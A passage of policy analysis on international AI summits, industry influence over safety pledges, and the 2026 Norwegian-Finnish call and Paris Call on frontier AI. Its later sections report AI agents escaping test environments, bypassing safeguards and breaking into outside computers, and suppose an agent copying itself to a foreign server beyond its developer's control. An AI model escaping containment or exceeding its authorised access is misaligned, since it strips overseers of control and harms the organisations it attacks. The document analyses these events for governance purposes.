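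Supporters of the Seoul pledge can also point out that lawmakers have built on it. Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules that rely on safety frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI with systemic risk can show compliance by signing a code of practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

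The Seoul pledge probably helped legislation along, though it was not the only cause, because a legislator can more easily require a document that a dozen companies have produced than one that only three have. It clearly did not prevent legislation in Europe and California. The California law also applies only to large developers, so it is a poor example of a barrier to small ones.

Company influence can continue while a law is being written. Industry also participated in the EU code, and Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts weakened it until protections for human rights became optional. Mistral, a challenger to the American leaders, took part in similar lobbying. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that Cédric O, a former French minister who had co-founded the company, pressed for an exemption from the AI Act that would have benefited it. Smaller developers may complain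 about capture even when they are not its victims. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's index, Mistral told Axios that "a handful of companies" deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else was itself a risk.

The need for information also does not explain why companies should help write the remedy. A developer can hand over test results without choosing the threshold that the model must stay below, much as a drug company supplies trial data to a regulator that decides whether to approve the drug. Attending a summit does not guarantee that a company will share the information either. Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. Nearly six months later, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

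### The New Delhi commitments

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments on 19 February 2026. Some reports call them the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The 13 developers that made the commitments include leading international companies and Indian firms such as Sarvam and Soket.

They promised to share "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI, in the minister's words as reported by LatestLY, to give governments better evidence for policy on jobs and other subjects. They also promised to improve tests of AI systems in different languages and cultural settings, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Vaishnaw said this would help AI work effectively in the Global South, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported.

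Fortune called the two "safety commitments", a generous description if "safety" means what it meant at the Seoul summit. As announced, neither deals with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and neither would require a company to hold back a model. Tests in more languages could help a little with catastrophic risk, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, but Vaishnaw did not give that as the reason.

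Both promises also suit the signatories' business interests. Companies that want Indian customers need models that work in Indian languages, and AI Now noted before the summit that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were expanding there. Usage data may be valuable to labour ministries, but the companies hold it and can choose what to release. Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned about companies that share favourable examples of AI use to make regulation seem unnecessary. The New Delhi pledge is more open to that tactic than the Seoul one, which at least obliges companies to write about their own worst cases.

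### Whether a bigger crowd reduces capture

The Seoul and New Delhi summits suggest that wider attendance does not weaken the companies. The strictest pledge came from Seoul, where, according to a researcher at the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), civil society was barely present and companies sent legal representatives instead of chief executives. New Delhi, the most open summit, had open registration but produced a much weaker pledge, and the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic posed there for a photograph with the Indian prime minister.

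Two summits are too few to show that larger attendance weakens pledges, especially since the hosts had different priorities and the American companies were less willing by 2026 to accept limits on their models. The comparison does show that a summit can admit almost everyone while the companies keep their privileged access, because private meetings, personal status and control of information work just as well at a larger summit.

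Wider attendance could still help if it let outsiders take part in the drafting, or gave them the money and expertise to question what companies tell officials. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, more technical staff in government and civil society, and better access to policymaking for civil society groups. In the AI Accountability Lab's summary *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane's team draws on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries and proposes binding rules for contacts between governments and industry. A host could adopt some of these measures at a summit of any size, for example by publishing records of its meetings with companies and each draft of a pledge.

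Outsiders such as the Midas Project, METR and SaferAI have so far done the most to hold the companies to their commitments, by checking published documents after the Seoul summit. They could do this without attending the summit, but they needed a public text with a deadline and a list of signatories. Even then, they could only embarrass the companies that had fallen short.

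## What moved the Paris and New Delhi agendas away from catastrophic risk

Companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and scientists had just finished the report that ministers in Seoul had been waiting for. The French organisers had plenty of material for a summit on dangerous AI, but they focused on other subjects, as the Indian organisers did a year later. Safety advocates tend to blame the growing number of participants, though over the same period the host and the American government also changed, and countries began to compete much harder for AI investment.

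### What governments wrote

The change is easiest to see in the four main texts: *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), the ministers' statement published with *The Seoul Declaration* (2024), the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the version of the New Delhi declaration published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

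| Summit | Gravest danger in the text | What governments promised to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including from "issues of control" | Intensify their cooperation on frontier risk and support an international research network |
| Seoul (ministers) | "severe risks" from models that help with chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight | Work out thresholds for severe risk before the French summit |
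| Paris | None | Keep addressing risks "to information integrity" |
| New Delhi | None, apart from "potential security aspects" | Nothing specific; they recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" |

The Seoul statement shows that a summit can widen its agenda and still address catastrophic risk. Ministers wrote six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The paragraphs on weapons and human oversight are more precise than anything in the Bletchley text.

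Governments devoted three sentences of the Paris text to safety, in which they only "note" the earlier voluntary commitments. In diplomatic language, "noting" something is just short of ignoring it and far below endorsing it, according to a commentary published by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade. In the New Delhi text a year later, governments did not mention the earlier summits. The text's phrase about security could cover cyberattacks, but it could equally mean protecting a company's AI system from theft.

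### Where the organisers put safety

The French organisers divided the Paris programme into public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was one part of the trust theme. Banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais carried the slogan "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Campos and Touzet's article for RUSI. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a sharply critical editorial in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

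The remark fits badly with the International AI Safety Report, which the organisers relegated to a side event. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that about 100 experts wrote its 298 pages and that France was one of more than 30 countries that supported the project. The experts discussed AI systems escaping human control, but also hacking and biological attacks, for which they found emerging evidence. Someone who thinks human extinction is a fantasy could still want ministers to hear about those attacks.

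The programme in New Delhi was so large that catastrophic risk was bound to come up somewhere. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a session where academics, policymakers and industry leaders became increasingly worried about AI agents that act on their own. At an AI Safety Connect event, the digital ministers of Singapore and Malaysia and the head of the OECD discussed how governments could coordinate on safety, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. People of that rank rarely attend side events, so the subject got more attention from senior officials in New Delhi than the declaration suggests.

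### The promises that fell due

A month before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues wanted it to include progress reports on the companies' safety frameworks, the scientific report and the network of AI safety institutes. Work continued on all three, mostly outside the summit.

Wildeford counted new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and concluded that a voluntary commitment now covered every leading company investing billions of dollars in AI, but noticed that hardly anyone seemed to care. Campos and Touzet complain that the organisers left the companies' follow-up out of the programme. This spared scrutiny of Mistral, the French developer that the hosts were promoting, which had signed the Seoul pledge but published nothing.

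Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada had also launched safety institutes since the Seoul summit, according to *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. Wildeford adds institutes in India and China, but cautions that the French and Indian ones are mainly joint programmes between existing organisations and have no new resources, and that the Chinese one is a consortium of eight existing institutions.

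The New Delhi summit drew a similar complaint. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises Marília Maciel's argument that the new charters, coalitions and platforms added to a crowded field while governments failed to follow up on earlier summits.

Catastrophic risk therefore became less prominent in the declarations and on the main stages, while the technical work continued with less political attention. At least six causes could explain this change.

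| Possible cause | What one would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Wider participation | Newcomers ask for other subjects, and the agenda follows their wishes |
| The host's industrial aims | The agenda turns when the host changes, and investment dominates |
| The change of American administration | Safety keeps its place until the election of November 2024 |
| Competition between the United States and China | Governments avoid subjects that might slow down their own developers |
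| Company lobbying | The agenda follows what companies ask for |
| A change in what governments think urgent | Governments also cut their own safety work at home |

### What the participants wanted

The best evidence on participation comes from two consultations that France's partners held between September and December 2024. Make.org, a platform for public consultations, asked visitors to its website, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" The *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024) gives the number of participants as 11,661, and *Citizens’ consultation results* reports that they made 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, separately consulted more than 200 experts from universities, charities, unions and scientific organisations on five continents.

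The question invited hopeful answers about useful applications, but the organisers still found strong support for shared safety standards. *Citizens and Experts Unite* lists a public report card on companies' commitments and "clear thresholds for oversight". The report card would have been an official version of what the Midas Project did on its own after the Seoul deadline passed, and the thresholds resemble those that ministers had hoped to have ready for Paris.

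The participants asked for safety measures, but they also wanted other subjects covered. The organisers' five priority areas include AI education, energy efficiency, and applications in healthcare and climate action. This supports the safety advocates' worry that more people bring more topics. But the French government dropped the safety measures and kept most of the other topics.

These consultations have weaknesses. People chose to take part, so they may have cared more about AI than the average citizen. "Safe AI" covers much more than preventing catastrophe, and most of the citizens probably had scams or biased systems in mind. The Future Society, which collected the experts' views and helped publish the joint results, has its own interest in strong governance.

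A survey after the summit supports the same conclusion but has similar faults. Renaissance Numérique (2025) and The Future Society held a workshop with 61 participants alongside the summit, then asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten possible ways of governing AI. The organisations agreed most strongly on legally binding "red lines" for high-risk AI. Renaissance Numérique itself calls the sample limited. Still, if civil society groups had pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda, it would be odd for the groups around the summit to favour binding limits most.

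### Texts that were ready before the crowds arrived

Participants at the Paris summit could not have changed the wording of its statement much, because officials had already finished it. The Council of the European Union (2025) sent member states the text on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, as the statement "to be adopted" there. Transformer had leaked a draft the week before and found the final version identical.

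The New Delhi text was ready even earlier. The Council of the European Union's copy of the draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is dated 10 February, six days before the summit opened. It still has the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" for the signatories' names. The body, including the whole passage on security, is the same as in the final declaration apart from small corrections of grammar and spelling.

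Governments could still have weakened the text, since they negotiated the drafts. The Council's officials called the February version "revised", and an earlier one may have had stronger language that some government disliked. This is plausible because Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States all signed, and a text that all six can accept is unlikely to contain much that anyone could object to. Maciel sees the cautious phrasing as a retreat from even modest collective ambition, which fits the argument about the least willing signatory, at least for New Delhi.

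Broader participation doesn't explain why the governments that had been at Bletchley accepted the move away from catastrophic risk. The 28 countries that signed the declaration there in 2023 agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but most of them later signed texts that left this out. In Paris, 22 of them signed, all except the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines. In New Delhi, 26 signed, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. Newcomers may have made the drafts blander, but the founding members did not insist on keeping the subject, and neither of the hosts, France and India, was a newcomer.

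### Who filled the New Delhi programme

In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), Apar Gupta analysed the programme of 793 public events just before the summit opened. Gupta is a lawyer and the founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. He found that central and state government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the sessions. Multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent, and some of the business associations also sponsored the summit and helped shape its ideas. That leaves about a quarter, roughly 200 events, for universities, charities, international organisations and others.

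In what he calls a "rough" keyword analysis, Gupta also found that words such as "innovation", "growth", "productivity" and "infrastructure" appeared throughout the agenda. "Human rights", "accountability", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries.

Growth and investment took time at the summits away from both extreme risks and present harms. This is the strongest evidence that including civil society did not move the agenda. If it had, rights and discrimination, the concerns these groups are supposed to have raised, should have taken the place of catastrophic risk.

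A count of titles can miss what sessions cover. A session called "AI for growth" may include a long discussion of biased hiring software, and a rights group may give its event a neutral title to avoid trouble with the host. Gupta mentions that the space for Indian rights groups has been shrinking. The search terms he lists also include none about catastrophic risk. In *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Amber Sinha (2026) reaches the same conclusion as Gupta, using an Internet Freedom Foundation analysis that also covered side events. Gupta founded that group, so the two articles don't provide independent evidence.

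The governments of poorer countries did better than civil society. Most of the New Delhi declaration covers access to computing power, skills and locally useful applications, which many of these governments care about. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as having "widened the lens" from frontier risks to development. Wider participation by states may therefore have had some effect, although India had its own reasons to choose these subjects.

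### Investment

Both hosts wanted money for their own AI industries. The day before the Paris summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure in France. According to Torchio, 70 companies then pledged €150 billion through a European initiative. Macron boasted that France was "back in the race". Wildeford thought the investment was a real step forward for France but pointed out that nobody had said how many years the spending would take.

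The Indian figures are just as uncertain. Fortune's headline put the "boost" from the New Delhi summit at $200 billion, while Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, claimed infrastructure commitments of more than $250 billion, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Ministers have an incentive to report high totals, and a summit pledge can include projects that a company had already planned. But the totals show what the hosts wanted to publicize. Sinha thinks both governments ran their summits as trade events and put domestic investment above every other objective.

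The timing also indicates that France decided to change the summit's focus well before it knew who would win the American election, and before most participants had been invited to take part. In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, leaders already looked forward to the "AI Action Summit" in France. Caroli argues in her CSIS analysis that leaders in Paris preferred to talk about action and faster progress rather than the risks that had worried people at Bletchley. The French working groups, which covered the same themes as the later programme, started in the summer of 2024.

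Host interests may explain Bletchley as well. According to the commentary on eTrade for all, Britain had staked much of its digital diplomacy on AI safety and hoped to become a global centre for safety research and policy. A British government with an expert taskforce gained from a summit on safety, much as a French government with Mistral gained from one on innovation. The explanation therefore applies more widely, but it is also easier to abuse, since one can find a national interest behind almost any agenda after the event. It is convincing for Paris mainly because the organisers set the title and themes early and openly belittled the alternative.

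### Washington

The new American administration was hostile to the summits' earlier focus on catastrophic risk. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety" (quoted in Mark MacCarthy, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, 2025).

Torchio also reports that the United States objected to mentions of existential risk, the environment and the UN. Comparing these objections with the Paris text gives a rough idea of Washington's influence on it. The text leaves out existential risk but keeps the environment and refers to the UN several times. A French government editing the text to win an American signature would be unlikely to meet one demand and ignore the other two. More likely, the French organisers did not want to include existential risk anyway. But Transformer leaked only a late draft, so they may have dropped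 an earlier mention of it at American request and then given up on meeting the other demands.

The New Delhi text is much closer to what the United States wanted. It doesn't mention existential risk or the UN's work on AI, and it treats energy use as a matter of efficiency. This time the United States signed. India had reasons to avoid a quarrel, because American tariffs had hit it hard and it had just negotiated a trade deal. It also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and supply chains. But Sinha judged India's own AI guidelines to be as light as regulation can be, so the Indian government may not have needed persuading.

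Britain gave the opposite reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement, complaining that it dealt too little with national security. If that was the real reason, Britain wanted the statement to say more about dangerous AI, and stronger language on security might have won its signature while pushing the United States further away. Britain may also have wanted to avoid standing apart from Washington.

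### The race with China

Torchio blames the race between the United States and China for the general turn away from safety. Campos and Touzet recount that in the weeks before the Paris summit, OpenAI announced its $500 billion Stargate project and the Bank of China proposed to spend $137 billion on AI infrastructure. At the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that "the AI race is far from over". A government that thinks it is falling behind is unlikely to want to discuss when developers should stop.

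The United States and China were already rivals when they both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. China also signed the Paris text, and both signed in New Delhi. Competition between them could therefore explain the shift away from catastrophic risk only if it became much stronger in 2024, which is plausible but hard to measure.

The AI race probably affected the summits through their hosts. Macron presented France as the leader of a third way between the United States and China, and he needed investment to make that credible. Without the race, France might have had less reason to turn a safety summit into an event for raising money. The race explains why so many governments wanted investment, and the host's industrial aims explain why investment took over the summit, so the two explanations are better treated as complementary than as competing.

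### What the companies wanted

Companies were prominent at both summits. Transformer complains of endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups at the Paris summit. In New Delhi, companies and their associations organised a third of the programme.

But the companies wanted different things, and the heads of two leading developers gave warnings during the Paris summit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might arrive within five years, and that economists and philosophers should spend more time on what the world should be like afterwards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected something similar by 2030 at the latest and asked for "greater focus and urgency". If these two had controlled the agenda, the summit would have given catastrophic risk more attention. Developers trying to catch up gained most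 from the shift away from it.

People who believe companies influenced the agendas don't agree on the direction of that influence either. Vance suggested that large incumbents ask for safety regulations for their own benefit, which would mean that lobbying had kept safety on the agenda before he helped to remove it. Wildeford replies that the big technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. Gupta and Transformer document companies' access, but neither describes a company asking a host to drop catastrophic risk. Such lobbying may well have happened in private.

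### Whether governments stopped worrying

Governments may simply have changed their minds, though MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks most of them never believed in the most extreme risks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and hundreds of prominent people signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By his account, politicians were embarrassed to endorse these "science-fiction fears" and afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the vague phrase "AI safety" to satisfy everyone. On this view, Bletchley was an exception and the later summits returned to normal. *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit*, by the British consultancy Public First, likewise argues that wider forces had been at work almost since Bletchley ended, so French diplomacy alone was not to blame.

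Governments' work at home did not entirely follow the summits' move away from catastrophic risk. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Soon after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. These risks cover most of what ministers had worried about in Seoul, except loss of control. In Britain at least, the government moved the subject from summit diplomacy to security officials and stopped calling it "safety".

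France and India, the two governments that set the agendas, did less. Their institutes had few resources, and French officials spoke of "exaggerated anxieties" about AI risks. A sincere difference in beliefs probably contributed in Paris. It is hard to separate from the industrial aims, because people who hope to profit from a technology find it easier to think that its dangers are exaggerated. But Bouverot and her colleagues may simply have found the evidence for extreme risks weak, as many computer scientists do.

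### Failure or good riddance

The harshest criticism of the Paris summit came from people who regard loss of control of AI as a serious possibility. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the omission of catastrophic risks from the draft statement "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Wildeford thought the summit had failed at its one purpose, to agree on where AI is going and how to prepare for it, and he was glad that the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign. Torchio, a milder critic, called Macron's wider ambitions "commendable" but objected that the final text had no substantial commitments on safety.

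MacCarthy welcomed the change. He thinks talk of human extinction distracts governments from risks that researchers can already test for, and he hoped the Paris summit would marginalise it for good. He regretted that the Americans and the British had not signed the Paris Statement, because their signatures would have helped. But his list of real risks consists of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and the statement deals only with disinformation. By his own standard, governments dropped two serious dangers along with the one he considers imaginary. Weapons and cyberattacks are also where he and Russell ought to agree.

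He is also mistaken that the Seoul summit focused almost entirely on safety, since ministers there signed seven paragraphs on innovation and inclusivity.

The commentary on eTrade for all defends Paris on other grounds, calling the summit "a triumph of clarity and purpose" because governments turned from speculative long-term risks to jobs, the public interest and market concentration. It also welcomes the new public interest AI platform, whose nine founding countries include Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, India and Chile. These are reasonable priorities for countries that will buy AI rather than build it. They are weaker reasons for omitting catastrophic risk, because one statement can cover both biological weapons and jobs, as the ministers' statement in Seoul did.

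Supporters of inclusion were no happier with New Delhi than safety advocates were. Gupta regarded the summit as a spectacle, and Sinha thought India had wasted an opportunity to unite middle-sized powers against the dominance of a few companies and two countries. The mood had been more hopeful after Paris, when Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported a consensus that the summit had opened more room for competing visions of AI, though with no guarantee that they would win. By New Delhi, ministries and companies ran most of the programme.

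### What four summits can prove

Four summits provide only three changes to compare, too few to separate six possible causes, most of which grew stronger over time. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, more countries took part, the AI race intensified and governments announced more investment. Each of these trends coincides with the declining attention to safety in the declarations, so the timing alone cannot show which of them, if any, contributed to it.

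Seoul is the most useful comparison because attendance fell there while the number of topics grew, and ministers still wrote clearly about severe risks. A summit can therefore add topics without adding participants or dropping catastrophic risk. Seoul can't show what would have happened if the same hosts had invited a hundred countries.

The dates and drafts are better evidence than the totals. France chose the new title before the American election, and the wording was finished before the participants arrived. The participants whom the French organisers consulted wanted safety standards but did not get them. The main cause of the change at Paris was therefore most likely the host's own aims, driven by the race for investment, while American hostility made it harder to return to the old agenda. This conclusion depends on documents that happened to become public, and a record of the negotiations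 could overturn it.

The cause is harder to identify at New Delhi, because the host's preferences, American wishes and the long list of signatories all favoured a declaration that left out catastrophic risk. Removing any one of these factors might have changed very little. Wide participation by states may have contributed to the omission, though the Indian government had strong reasons to write much the same declaration even for only 20 countries.

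The most informative case would be a summit as open as New Delhi, hosted by a government that wanted to discuss weapons and loss of control. If the host kept those subjects on the main stage and in the declaration, that would disprove the claim that large summits cannot deal with catastrophic risk. A failed attempt would give safety advocates much better evidence for that claim than they have now. The Swiss government has the first chance to test this in 2027.

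## Small coalitions and universal meetings on frontier AI risk

Other governments returned to frontier risk before Switzerland's summit, which is due in June 2027. During 2026, AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told the podcast Global Dispatches that such incidents were the reason for a special summit in Barbados. By Gill's count, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

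Norway and Finland, and later France, brought together a small group to support a text on frontier AI, then invited others to sign it. The UN held larger meetings that did not try to negotiate a text. If wider participation weakens work on catastrophic risk, that work should have gone better in the small groups than in the large meetings.

### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their call at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September 2026. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that they were responding to concerns that people from AI companies had raised, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

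The leaders' full statement, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is less than a page long. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that AI must stay under human control. They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

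The call is much firmer than the Paris or New Delhi declarations, but the signatories mostly ask others to act. They want companies to accept "mandatory" testing, but only governments can make testing compulsory, and the signatories did not promise to propose such laws at home. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, sets up no agency and specifies no thresholds. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by early 2025, and the Norwegian and Finnish plan depends on someone finishing that work.

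Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors need those governments' consent to enter. An AI agency would need the same consent from the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, but neither country signed.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, on behalf of 20 states and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The states included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova as well as Germany, Canada and Australia, but not Britain or France. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News article in Global Issues. That is more states than signed the Bletchley Declaration, even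 though this text covers only frontier AI.

The method helps explain the total. Governments that joined after the launch had to accept the text as it was, so the least willing could stay out but could not ask for softer wording or veto it.

The leaders of Norway and Finland also offered poorer countries a benefit while keeping the focus on safety. They asked governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. A Kenyan official who wants help judging imported models has a reason to support this, and such help is also safety work.

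AlgorithmWatch, the non-profit that had defended a wider agenda at Bletchley, thought the call was too slow. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that its managing director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the effort but said politicians were losing control of the companies rather than of a technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the American government could already enforce European law and existing laws against hacking. He argued that the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison and their companies faced fines in the billions.

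Spielkamp is probably right about the speed, and nothing prevents governments from doing both. But a prosecution for hacking comes after the damage, whereas testing before release is meant to prevent it. His proposal also depends on Washington and Brussels, and gives countries such as Kenya no role. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, agreed that the powers exist. She told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to the news agency Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Yet the Commission's president signed a call for a new institution.

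The same article describes an open letter of 13 October in which about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for stricter measures than the leaders had. They thought companies' voluntary promises were not enough and wanted developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first. They also wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant incidents.

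### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company heads, researchers and experts, in Paris and by video. Safety had been a minor theme at the 2025 summit he hosted, and this time he wanted signatures on a text devoted to it. The Élysée published its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) the same evening, so officials had probably agreed on most of the wording beforehand. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text and a list of signatories.

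Governments and companies signed the same document, but only political leaders signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. The two texts differ most on testing, reporting and shutdown.

| Subject | Norwegian and Finnish call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for evaluators | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
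| Incident reporting | Leaders ask governments to share reports of serious incidents | Signatories see value in stronger reporting and in exploring whether a new mechanism would help |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers will build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use |

The signatories of the Paris Call also committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which should focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, and policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

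The number of signatories changed from day to day. Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, an article for the technology news site The Next Web. The Dutch government's list, from 10 November, has nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. It has nine companies and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which Stanciuc included. By 20 November UN News reported 17 states and ten developers. Three days later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He was counting people, so his 18 may not mean 18 countries.

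OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on every list of signatories. Some of the other companies, such as the video software maker Synthesia, have little to do with frontier risk. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta don't object to all voluntary promises, since both had signed a White House accord on safety measures in September. They may have preferred promises made to their own government.

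### Whether the Paris Call has teeth

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. She also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how the commitments would be enforced.

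The wording of the clauses supports the criticism. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that admitted no evaluators could reply that none had been appropriate. This is a practical worry, because six months after companies promised at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, that promise was still largely unfulfilled.

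A stronger sentence commits everyone to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Its effect depends on those standards, and it requires nothing of developers in countries that have none. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states might monitor models in different ways.

The clauses on reporting are the weakest. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, but they do not say who must report what, to whom, or how quickly. The clauses fall well short of the registry that the 400 scientists wanted.

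The promise on shutdown is the most useful, because it covers training and internal use, and some of the incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models. If an agent in training starts to attack an outside company, the developer should, under the Paris Call, have a way to stop the training run. But if the agent has already copied itself to a rented server abroad, the developer may no longer control the copy. Developers also can't shut down downloaded copies of models they publish openly, as Mistral does, because they don't control those copies either.

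In the Paris Call, the developers also do not say when they would use the switch. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to hold back a model whose risks passed a threshold, but did not promise a mechanism for stopping one that was already running. A company that kept both promises would have a limit and a means of enforcing it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, but by mid-2026 they had weakened the Seoul promise to pause, which left them with less reason to use the switch.

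The Paris call seems to be worded so cautiously because its hosts needed companies to sign it. The Norwegian and Finnish call needed no company signatures, so it could include any demand. In the Paris text, the heaviest qualifications are in the clause that would burden developers the most, while the promise on whistleblowers, which only policymakers have to keep, has hardly any. The drafts are not public, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits what happened with earlier pledges.

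In a later video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that accepting the Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets. That would give the Call real enforcement, since even Google and Meta want European customers. However, its vague clauses would have to become precise rules before customs officers or regulators could apply them, and France alone could not write such rules for the EU's single market.

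Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 offers a different route. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to give AI a prominent place in it, according to Libnanews. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have not signed the Paris Call, but both belong to the G20. Britain could put parts of the call to them there, though they could then weaken those parts.

### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

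The narrowest format is bilateral. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

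An incident channel between the United States and China could prevent misunderstandings. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened and share what the developer knew. No larger meeting can do this as quickly, and few governments would share such details in front of a hundred others.

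Other countries depend on what the two governments choose to tell them. If the agent broke into a bank in Nairobi instead, neither government would have to use the channel to tell Kenya. The two governments can also agree to protect their own developers from outside pressure, with no one else present to object. The dialogue therefore includes the essential states, which both calls lack, but has almost none of the legitimacy of a broader meeting.

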